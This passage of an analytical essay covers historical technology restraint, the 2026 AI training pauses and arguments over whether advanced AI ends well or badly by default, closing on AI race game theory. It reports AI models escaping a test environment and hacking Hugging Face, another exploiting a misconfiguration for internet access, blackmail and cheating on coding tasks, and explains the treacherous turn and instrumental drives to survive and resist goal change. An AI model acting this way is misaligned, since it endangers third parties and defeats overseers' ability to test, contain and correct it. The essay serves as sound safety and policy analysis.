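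Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue genetic modification of humans, even though it could make a country more competitive, and that they reached this position without explicit coordination. She attributes this to shared judgement or fear of disgrace, which often lead people to act alike without a world government to make them. China's punishment of a scientist whose work in this field had put it ahead supports her to some extent. As with human cloning, however, any competitive gain would have taken decades, and parents can already avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos. A country that gave up AI would notice the loss much sooner.

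### Weapons that states gave up

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. His advisers believed these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and could give poorer states a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no system of inspections.

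The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. For most of two decades, the United States had complied with the convention while the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale.

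The United States showed real restraint in giving up biological weapons, since they worked and the army had wanted them, but the sacrifice was less impressive. Grace includes biological weapons among the valuable technologies that people have held back, then wonders whether they "just aren't useful". Nixon could give them up without waiting for proof of Soviet compliance because he still had nuclear weapons. The Soviet breach offers the more important lesson for AI, which is that a ban on something people can do in an ordinary-looking laboratory needs a way to detect violations.

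Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they are so valuable to the states that have them. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so between 71 and 76 per cent of the states in that count do not. The count includes programmes that states only considered, and dropping one of those is much easier than giving up a bomb. South Africa, however, built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

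The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. North Korea did, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Some states chose not to build nuclear weapons because they disliked them, and others because the United States promised to protect them or threatened to withdraw its protection. Restraint for these reasons would count for little under AI Impacts' definition, but it is still strong evidence against the idea that every state able to build a decisive weapon will do so.

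Non-proliferation is much weaker evidence that people could have prevented nuclear weapons altogether. It limits how many states have the bomb, after five had already tested one. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement that let the leading developers keep advanced systems and stopped others from building them. Preventing AGI would require the leading developers themselves to hold back, as Berg and his colleagues did, but for far longer than their seven months.

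### Refusals that carried a cost

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government sped up the country's exit from nuclear power, which had supplied more than a fifth of its electricity. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. Germany gave up a large source of low-carbon power that it knew how to run, but it had substitutes, as one would predict from the Mechanize founders' argument. The policy bound only Germany, so other countries could use nuclear power without breaking it. France kept its reactors, and in 2025 Belgium repealed its own phase-out law.

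Grace also mentions vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that she says was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s because of safety concerns. A single agency held back a valuable technology without any international agreement. Critics of nuclear phase-outs and slow drug approval think such caution did more harm than good, but even if they are right, both cases show that governments can resist strong incentives for decades.

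### How AI compares

The table gives rough judgements about the conditions in each case.

| Case | Military value | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Who could build it | Substitutes | Point of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Uncertain | With difficulty | A small field of laboratories | Slower research methods | Research grants |
| Heritable genome editing | Low | Often only after a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Embryo screening | Medical licences |
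| Biological weapons | Disputed | With difficulty | Many states | Other weapons | Weak |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Tests, yes; fuel plants, often | Dozens of states | An ally's protection | Enriched uranium and plutonium |
| Nuclear power | Low in itself | Easily | Dozens of states | Coal, gas, renewables | Reactor licences |
| The most advanced AI | High | Data centres, yes; what runs in them, hardly | A few companies | None for full automation | Advanced chips |

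AI is most like nuclear weapons, because both have great military value and depend on something physical that is hard to make. AI currently has even fewer capable actors, since only a few companies train the most advanced models. That should make an agreement easier to reach, though this advantage may not last as costs fall and methods spread.

Detection is harder because, although inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply, they can't tell from outside whether its chips are training a stronger model or serving customers. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme among civilian institutes.

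Maas names three conditions that seem to have helped states or firms hold back on their own: a long and uncertain development path with nothing profitable along the way, one institution in firm control of the technology, and public aversion. In 2022 he judged all three absent or weaker for AI. The first has since become even less favourable. Unlike a bomb programme, AI development earns money along the way, because companies sell each model while working on the next. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

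Governments and companies also have milder options than a ban. Grace lists several, including limiting the supply of computing power, moving researchers to safer projects and publishing less. She cites a precedent from the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged for journals to hold back nuclear research that could have helped Germany. Physicists had a strong norm of openness, but they changed it quickly once they feared that Germany was reading their work.

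### The pauses of 2026

AI companies themselves began to hold back some work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded by first stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Later, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the account on 18 August.

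OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Smaller training runs continued, however. Anthropic said at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Axios summed up both companies' position as "neither is stopping" in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

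In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). The public learned of this on 23 October. A day earlier, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses from a review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

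These pauses pass the three tests for restraint, since OpenAI could have continued, wanted to, and decided against it. But they also resemble what any firm does after an accident, as when an airline grounds its planes to replace a faulty part and plans to fly them again.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. This case is a little different because no accident prompted the delay. Amodei said Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment (getting a system to act as people intend) and would extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January. UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities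 to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei admits they will make up for part of the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. It still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that the company released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is a poor measure of what the delay cost.

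Anthropic has adopted another rule that is even harder to check. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use that model for safety work but not for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic itself decides which work belongs in which category.

### Calls for a common limit

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not call for a slowdown now.

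Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of development together, and for coordination with China. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Donald Trump, whose administration did not want to lose its lead over China. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that left them to police themselves.

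In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed possible terms for a binding law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing, accept embedded evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. The government could block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

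Eleven weeks after the September essay, none of this had produced a new law or real enforcement, as Axios noted in *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. The charge has some merit, since a company with $81 billion in new capital can pay for audits and wait three months more easily than a newcomer. But Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier. The economist Alex Tabarrok has also argued that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the public is following the AI debate and largely distrusts the industry (UA.News, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, 2026, a fuller Chinese version of its article).

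Antitrust law may prevent AI companies from slowing down together, even if they want to. A court may treat competitors that agree to limit what they produce as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Berg's group, by contrast, needed nobody's permission in 1974. A law requiring the slowdown would remove the problem, which is one reason the companies' appeals to government may be sincere even where they are also convenient.

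### How much time one company can buy

A pause by a single company delays the frontier only while that company stays ahead. Suppose the leader is g weeks ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for d weeks while the rival carries on. This delays the next advance by d or g weeks, whichever is smaller. A hypothetical leader that is ten weeks ahead and pauses for six delays the advance by six weeks. If it is only two weeks ahead, it delays the advance by two weeks and then falls behind. A pause by the company in second place does not change when the advance arrives, though it may make that company's own model safer.

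Pausing also uses up a company's lead. A company that starts ten weeks ahead and pauses for six has four weeks left, which is too little to repeat the pause. It can delay the advance by at most ten weeks in total unless it pulls ahead again or persuades others to stop too. If every company pauses for six weeks, the advance comes six weeks later and no company falls behind, so they can pause again.

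By Amodei's figures, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. A six-week delay is therefore about an eighth to a quarter of the American lead over China. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers would catch up within six to twelve months, although controls on chip exports might lengthen that.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says the pacing Dario Amodei proposes isn't nearly enough. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown, which would probably need an agreement with China. He wants the United States to show it is serious by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, and then negotiate with China. If China refused, the United States would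 resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

Whether a pause is feasible depends partly on what Amodei and others in his position do, so he can't settle the question by observing that nobody has arranged one. But Lifland also lacks a precedent for what he wants. Berg's moratorium was collective but short, and the most durable restraint on nuclear weapons began after the leading states had built them. Grace warns against dismissing a delay as worthless because it can't last forever, and a six-week delay does have value if engineers use it to fix something that would otherwise have gone wrong.

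OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a leading developer can stop valuable work when it thinks the danger is high enough, and still survive commercially. They haven't yet shown that rivals will stop at the same time, that outsiders could confirm that they had stopped, or that any developer will hold back while a competitor overtakes it. Anthropic could provide some evidence on the last point in January, when it must decide whether its safeguards are good enough for it to begin training.

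## Claims that advanced AI turns out well or badly by default

A six-week delay is worth having only if engineers can use the time to change how AI turns out. Many writers are confident that the default outcome is either catastrophe or abundance. Every such forecast is conditional, so a reader needs to know whose inaction the forecaster has assumed and whether the forecast already accounts for the efforts under way.

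The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than 20 years, sometimes attaches a condition to its claim that human extinction is the default outcome, and sometimes does not. MIRI's *The Problem* calls extinction the default outcome if governments do not step in to halt development. The institute's research leaders put the chance at more than 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response soon. On its "about" page, MIRI writes only that "the default outcome is human extinction".

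In MIRI's default scenario, governments do not act. Safety teams at AI companies keep working, but MIRI expects them to fail. Other people use "default" to mean a world where nobody works on safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 60 per cent with no safety work, 30 per cent with the present amount, and 10 per cent if a treaty is added. Two analysts who agree on all of this could still give the default risk as 60 per cent and 30 per cent, because they define "default" differently. A third might start from 30 per cent and then subtract something for the work of today's safety teams, which would count that work twice.

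### Catastrophe by default

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument that advanced AI could turn out badly by default. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, which would let it shape the whole future. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not be benevolent. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. The draft philosophy paper *Instrumental Convergence?* illustrates this with Sia, an imaginary AI whose desires nobody knows. Whatever Sia wants, she is more likely to get it if she survives and if nobody changes her desires.

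Resources help with nearly any goal. Humans are made of usable matter and need land, energy and food, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals could wipe them out without hating them. Bostrom concluded that the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

These theses are not enough to establish the conclusion. The orthogonality thesis implies that bad goals are possible, but how likely they are depends on how people build the machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, try to fill that gap with a claim about training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI.

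Their reason is that developers don't write an AI's goals into it. They adjust a vast number of parameters until the system behaves well in training, and many different motives could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate well, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which stopped being a good guide to health once people invented junk food. An AI might likewise acquire a goal that matches its developers' wishes in training but diverges from them when it has more options. In an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say the danger comes from an AI's indifference to people and doesn't require malice.

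Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could align a superintelligence with enough attempts, but that the first serious failure would leave no chance to try again. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains this to correct the common misreading that they think nobody could ever align one.

### Can testing and repair prevent it?

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" describes a problem with the natural safeguard of testing an AI before giving it any power. An AI that has bad goals and understands its situation has a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it, so a safe system and a dangerous one would both pass the tests.

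How much this undermines testing depends on how well a dangerous system can pretend to be safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that each test would detect a dangerous one 10 per cent of the time. If the system passes 20 independent tests, the odds that it is dangerous fall from 1 to 0.9^20, or about 0.12, which is a probability of about 11 per cent. If tests could never detect a dangerous system, the probability would stay at 50 per cent however many tests the system passed. Tests that resemble one another also provide less evidence than the first calculation suggests, because a system that fools one will probably fool the rest.

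The Mechanize founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), think this line of thought proves too much. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they point out that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody believes it without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence, including a model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that produced antisemitic abuse. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are recognisably human faults, and so count against the idea that AI systems have alien motives. This is less comforting than they suggest, because some people with recognisably human motives have become dictators, and a superintelligence could have much more power than any of them.

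Barnett and colleagues' criticism of the evolutionary comparison is better. Natural selection works only on the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts all the parameters directly, and they think it is more like the way a brain learns. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. But upbringing shapes people who already share a great deal of biology, which an AI system lacks when its training starts.

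The two sides disagree most about whether engineers will get the chance to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and a later one when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that engineers can test their methods only in the first period but need them to work in the second. Barnett and colleagues see a long stretch in between. They compare AI systems to Microsoft, which they say is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but can't take over the world. They say AI systems will spend time in a similar position, where people can find and correct problems, and that developers made each generation of models more obedient than the last in this way.

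MIRI replies that an AI with no real chance of taking over is in a fundamentally different situation from one that has such a chance, and that behaviour in one situation is little evidence of behaviour in the other. The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The models that hacked Hugging Face did not permanently escape human control, and OpenAI could strengthen its safeguards afterwards. This is the intermediate period Barnett and colleagues predicted. But the repairs they describe mostly concern systems that people can still contain, and tighter containment of a weaker system is poor evidence about what goals a stronger one would have.

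Barnett and colleagues are right to ask what behaviour in today's models would count against the theory. Without an answer, the evidence can't justify a probability above 90 per cent. It can't justify one close to zero either, because a claim that nobody can safely test in advance may still be true.

### Benefit by default

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI would have prevented. Jones (2023) quotes the manifesto's prediction that the human population can "quite easily" reach 50 billion and then grow further as people settle other planets. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) presents the manifesto as a challenge to pessimism and discusses how technology can raise the quality of life. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist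 Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disputes Andreessen's description of his own views.

Andreessen's best evidence is that technology has made most people far richer and healthier than their ancestors. This is weaker evidence that good outcomes happen by default, because people did a great deal to bring those benefits about. An article in Persuasion that is sceptical of AI doom says every major modern technology needed suitable regulation, including railways, aviation and nuclear energy. The record therefore supports optimism about technology when it is accompanied by inspectors, courts and safety rules.

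Sam Altman's optimism is more conditional. *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) describes several self-reinforcing processes: AI speeds up AI research, its earnings pay for more data centres, and robots eventually build more robots, until intelligence costs little more than the electricity to run it. Altman thinks people can adapt to almost anything and will find new work, as they did after the industrial revolution.

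Altman says abundant intelligence and energy can "theoretically" provide anything else, with "good governance" as a condition in brackets. Later he suggests that the best path is to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country, all of which are enormous tasks. He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and says a richer world will be able to consider new policies, which does not mean it will adopt them.

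In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi objects that Altman tries to persuade readers everything will be fine when the default is "for everything to be not fine". Altman can fairly reply that he named the safety problem himself. But he also wrote that "the takeoff has started" without explaining what happens if superintelligence arrives before anyone has solved alignment. By November 2026 he was calling for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, which suggests that he doesn't expect a gentle singularity to happen by default.

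Mechanize's case is much shorter. At the end of their essay on inevitability, Barnett and colleagues say the benefits of automating every job will probably far outweigh the downsides. The benefits they mention include abundance, medical cures, an end to chronic pain, better thinking and more capacity for joy.

In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller complains that this is a paragraph and a half of possibilities with no evidence. Keller agrees with the founders that technology does much to shape society, and expects trouble for that reason. Governments that live off natural resources need their citizens less and often treat them worse, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Full automation could put every government in that position. Past improvements in ordinary people's lives happened while rulers needed their work, so those improvements don't show what would happen once rulers no longer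 needed it.

Keller also argues that the route matters even when the end is the same. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. The founders' best reply is that delay also causes deaths. Keller accepts this and worries about children who will die if progress slows. The two sides still dispute whether extra time would improve the result enough to justify those deaths, and the founders offer no estimate. Their own forecast doesn't meet the standard of evidence they ask of Yudkowsky and Soares.

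### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to replace talk of defaults with a calculation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that surpass the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what having power would do for them.
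2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

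Each probability is conditional on all the earlier claims being true, so the chance that all six are true is P(1) × P(2 | 1) × … × P(6 | 1–5). Carlsmith arrived at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent by May 2022. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3 per cent from his own numbers, then raised it to about 4 per cent after deciding he had put the fourth claim too low. This was still slightly below Carlsmith's first figure, mainly because Shah was more hopeful about remedies. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland gave the six claims 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 30 per cent.

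None of these figures is a default in MIRI's sense. Carlsmith's estimate includes the chance that people notice trouble and correct it, whereas MIRI's 90 per cent is the risk if governments fail to respond. Comparing the two requires knowing how likely MIRI thinks a response is. Suppose, for illustration, that there were a 40 per cent chance of a worldwide halt, which would cut the risk to 10 per cent. With a 90 per cent risk if there is no halt, the overall risk would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58 per cent.

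Lifland and Soares think Carlsmith's method produces numbers that are too low. People hesitate to give very high probabilities because doing so feels overconfident, and multiplying six probabilities compounds the effect. Six claims at 95 per cent each give a combined probability of 74 per cent, but six at 80 per cent give only 26. Lifland adds that the list encourages readers to imagine one AI system and ask whether it would take over. Safety requires that no developer releases a system that would, which is harder to achieve. The six claims also cover only one kind of disaster, and Lifland put the risk from AI by any route at 35 to 40 per cent.

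In the comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith responded that refusing to break up a claim is also risky, because people may overlook how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that uses fewer premises and also states the argument the other way round. In reply to Lifland, he agreed that the report could put more emphasis on reaching a state where nobody releases a power-seeking system. But he thought that estimating the chance of a really good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

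A forecaster might say 80 per cent whenever she feels fairly confident. If she lists six things that must all happen for catastrophe, she gets a 26 per cent risk. If she lists six things that must all happen for safety, she gets a 26 per cent chance of safety, and so a 74 per cent risk. The multiplication is correct both times, but the answer depends on which outcome she divided into steps. Lifland is right that forecasters should state the argument both ways and try to reconcile the results, though even a reconciled figure would have no track record behind it.

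### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the claim that advanced AI turns out well or badly by default. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and to remain under human control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting them, which requires people and institutions to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to reorganise their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes can kill people.

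"AI as Normal Technology" expresses doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. It argues that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can decide how much of it to give a machine. It recommends that governments prepare to withstand accidents and misuse instead of trying to restrict powerful AI to a few hands. A "normal" outcome still takes effort. Aeroplanes became safe because investigators studied crashes and regulators acted on what they found, and this forecast likewise depends on institutions continuing to do their jobs.

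Some of the essay's claims look weaker now that AI systems have improved so much. In a 2026 open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that intelligence is something one can have more or less of. The *Persuasion* article calls intelligence a subjective judgement, like beauty. Alexander replies that models which are better at translation also tend to be better at sonnets and political forecasting, and he cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores. He recalls that critics noted in 2022 that models couldn't add one trophy to two. He now credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. He says progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just below human ability.

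Narayanan and Kapoor, whose newsletter was called *AI Snake Oil*, made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Ren offered bets against them, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would beat most trained forecasters by the end of November 2026, and an 85 per cent chance that a model would score above 90 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of August. The coding bet tests only whether rapid progress continues. The forecasting bet directly tests the claim that some human skills are hard to surpass by much, but Ren's 60 per cent was not a confident estimate.

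Better capabilities don't refute the argument about slow adoption, because a machine can prove a theorem without any hospital changing how it treats patients. A more serious problem for the argument is that AI companies can use new models in their own research long before hospitals or banks adopt them, so AI might speed up its own development while the rest of the economy changes slowly. Some dangers also don't depend on adoption. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in a company's test and reached the internet without any customer adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that ordinary security measures, like those OpenAI added, are the right answer. MIRI and the Mechanize founders were already arguing about whether such measures would hold against much more capable systems.

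### When a default belief discourages action

A person who expects catastrophe may work harder to prevent it or may give up. Which response is more reasonable depends on how much the work would reduce the risk.

Effort may shift the log-odds of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p) and its log-odds are L = ln(p/(1 − p)). Then p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which has slope dp/dL = p(1 − p), so a small shift in the log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times the shift. That factor is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, when p is 1 or 99 per cent. Elections work roughly like this, since a day of canvassing matters most when the race is close.

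Effort might instead remove a fixed share of the risk, as a seat belt prevents the same fraction of deaths on safe roads as on dangerous ones. If the share is s, the risk falls by s × p, so the same effort removes more risk when the risk is higher. The table compares the two rules for a hypothetical project that either lowers the log-odds by 0.1 or removes 2 per cent of the risk.

| Risk before the project | Fall if it lowers the log-odds by 0.1 | Fall if it removes 2 per cent of the risk |
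|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 points | 0.02 points |
| 10% | 0.86 points | 0.20 points |
| 50% | 2.50 points | 1.00 point |
| 90% | 0.94 points | 1.80 points |
| 99% | 0.10 points | 1.98 points |

Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent will expect the project to reduce it only slightly under either rule. Someone who puts it at 99 per cent will expect a small reduction under the log-odds rule but a large one under the other. Optimism therefore weakens the case for effort under both rules, while extreme pessimism weakens it only under the log-odds rule. Even a small reduction can be worthwhile, however. In a population of eight billion, cutting extinction risk by 0.09 percentage points would save about seven million lives on average.

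Under the log-odds rule, two people can also disagree widely about the risk and still have equal reason to act. A very small effort reduces the risk by the same amount at 90 per cent, MIRI's lower figure, as at 10 per cent, which is close to Carlsmith's later one. Whether a belief about the risk discourages someone depends on how much they think they could do to change it. A fatalist thinks they can do nothing to change it, and can believe this whether they put the risk at 30 per cent or 99.

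Critics who call warnings of doom fatalist have some evidence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced in an April 2022 post, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yudkowsky wrote that it was obvious humanity would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". Yet he proposed measuring dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so that people who thought the cause nearly hopeless could still count their progress. Such progress hardly changes the probability of survival, as the bottom row of the table shows.

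Yudkowsky and Soares now take a different line, saying in their book that "the situation is not hopeless" because nobody has built superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. MIRI calls for a worldwide ban and, as a first step, an "off switch", meaning the monitoring and legal arrangements that would let governments shut down frontier AI projects. Neither rule in the table describes this view well. MIRI thinks most small efforts achieve almost nothing and one very large effort would achieve a great deal. If a halt would cut the risk from 90 per cent to 10 (the 10 is an invented figure), then each percentage point that campaigners add to the chance of a halt lowers the overall risk by 0.8 points, which is a strong reason to campaign. Readers who remember the 90 per cent but forget that it assumes no halt may still despair, but whether they do is a separate question that needs its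 own evidence.

MIRI is much closer to fatalism about technical work. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could now find a way to align superintelligence, and thinks the task might take generations of researchers. Someone who accepts this has a reason to leave a company's safety team and lobby for a treaty to halt AI development. If Amodei is right that a halt is infeasible, the lobbying could not succeed, and that person will have given up safety work that might have helped.

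## How belief in an AI race can start one

Amodei opposes a halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. A government that reasons this way about a rival may bring about what it fears. It hears that the rival will not stop, expects to lose by waiting, and speeds up its work. The rival sees this, concludes that the government never meant to hold back, and speeds up too. Each now has good evidence that the other is racing, even if neither would have raced had they trusted each other. Fisher and Severini fear this process, but how much belief matters depends on what each side would gain by racing.

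### Two games

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. The game on the left is an assurance game, and the one on the right is a prisoner's dilemma.

| A country's choice and its rival's | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, rival holds back | 4 | 4 |
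| Races, rival holds back | 3 | 5 |
| Races, rival races | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back, rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let p be one country's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. In the assurance game, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so restraint is at least as good when p is 2/3 or more. A country that puts p at 75 per cent expects 3 from restraint and 2.75 from racing, so it holds back. If a story about the rival's determination to race lowers p to 60 per cent, the country expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. The rival sees this and races too, and both get 2 instead of 4. A country that believes its rival is peaceful can still start a race if it thinks the rival has heard an alarming story about it.

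The only change in the prisoner's dilemma is that the payoff for racing against a restrained rival is 5 instead of 3. If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, racing is now worth 3p + 2, which is always more than the 4p from restraint. Even a country certain of its rival's restraint would race, so neither alarming nor reassuring stories would change its decision.

The fear of being left behind is the same in both games, because a country facing a racer gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The games differ in what a country would do if it knew its rival had stopped, and people who argue for racing often don't address this. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, complained that President Biden's AI rules had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That suggests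 an assurance game, in which Chinese restraint could change the answer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma, since the prize would be there even if China stopped.

### Disagreements about the payoffs

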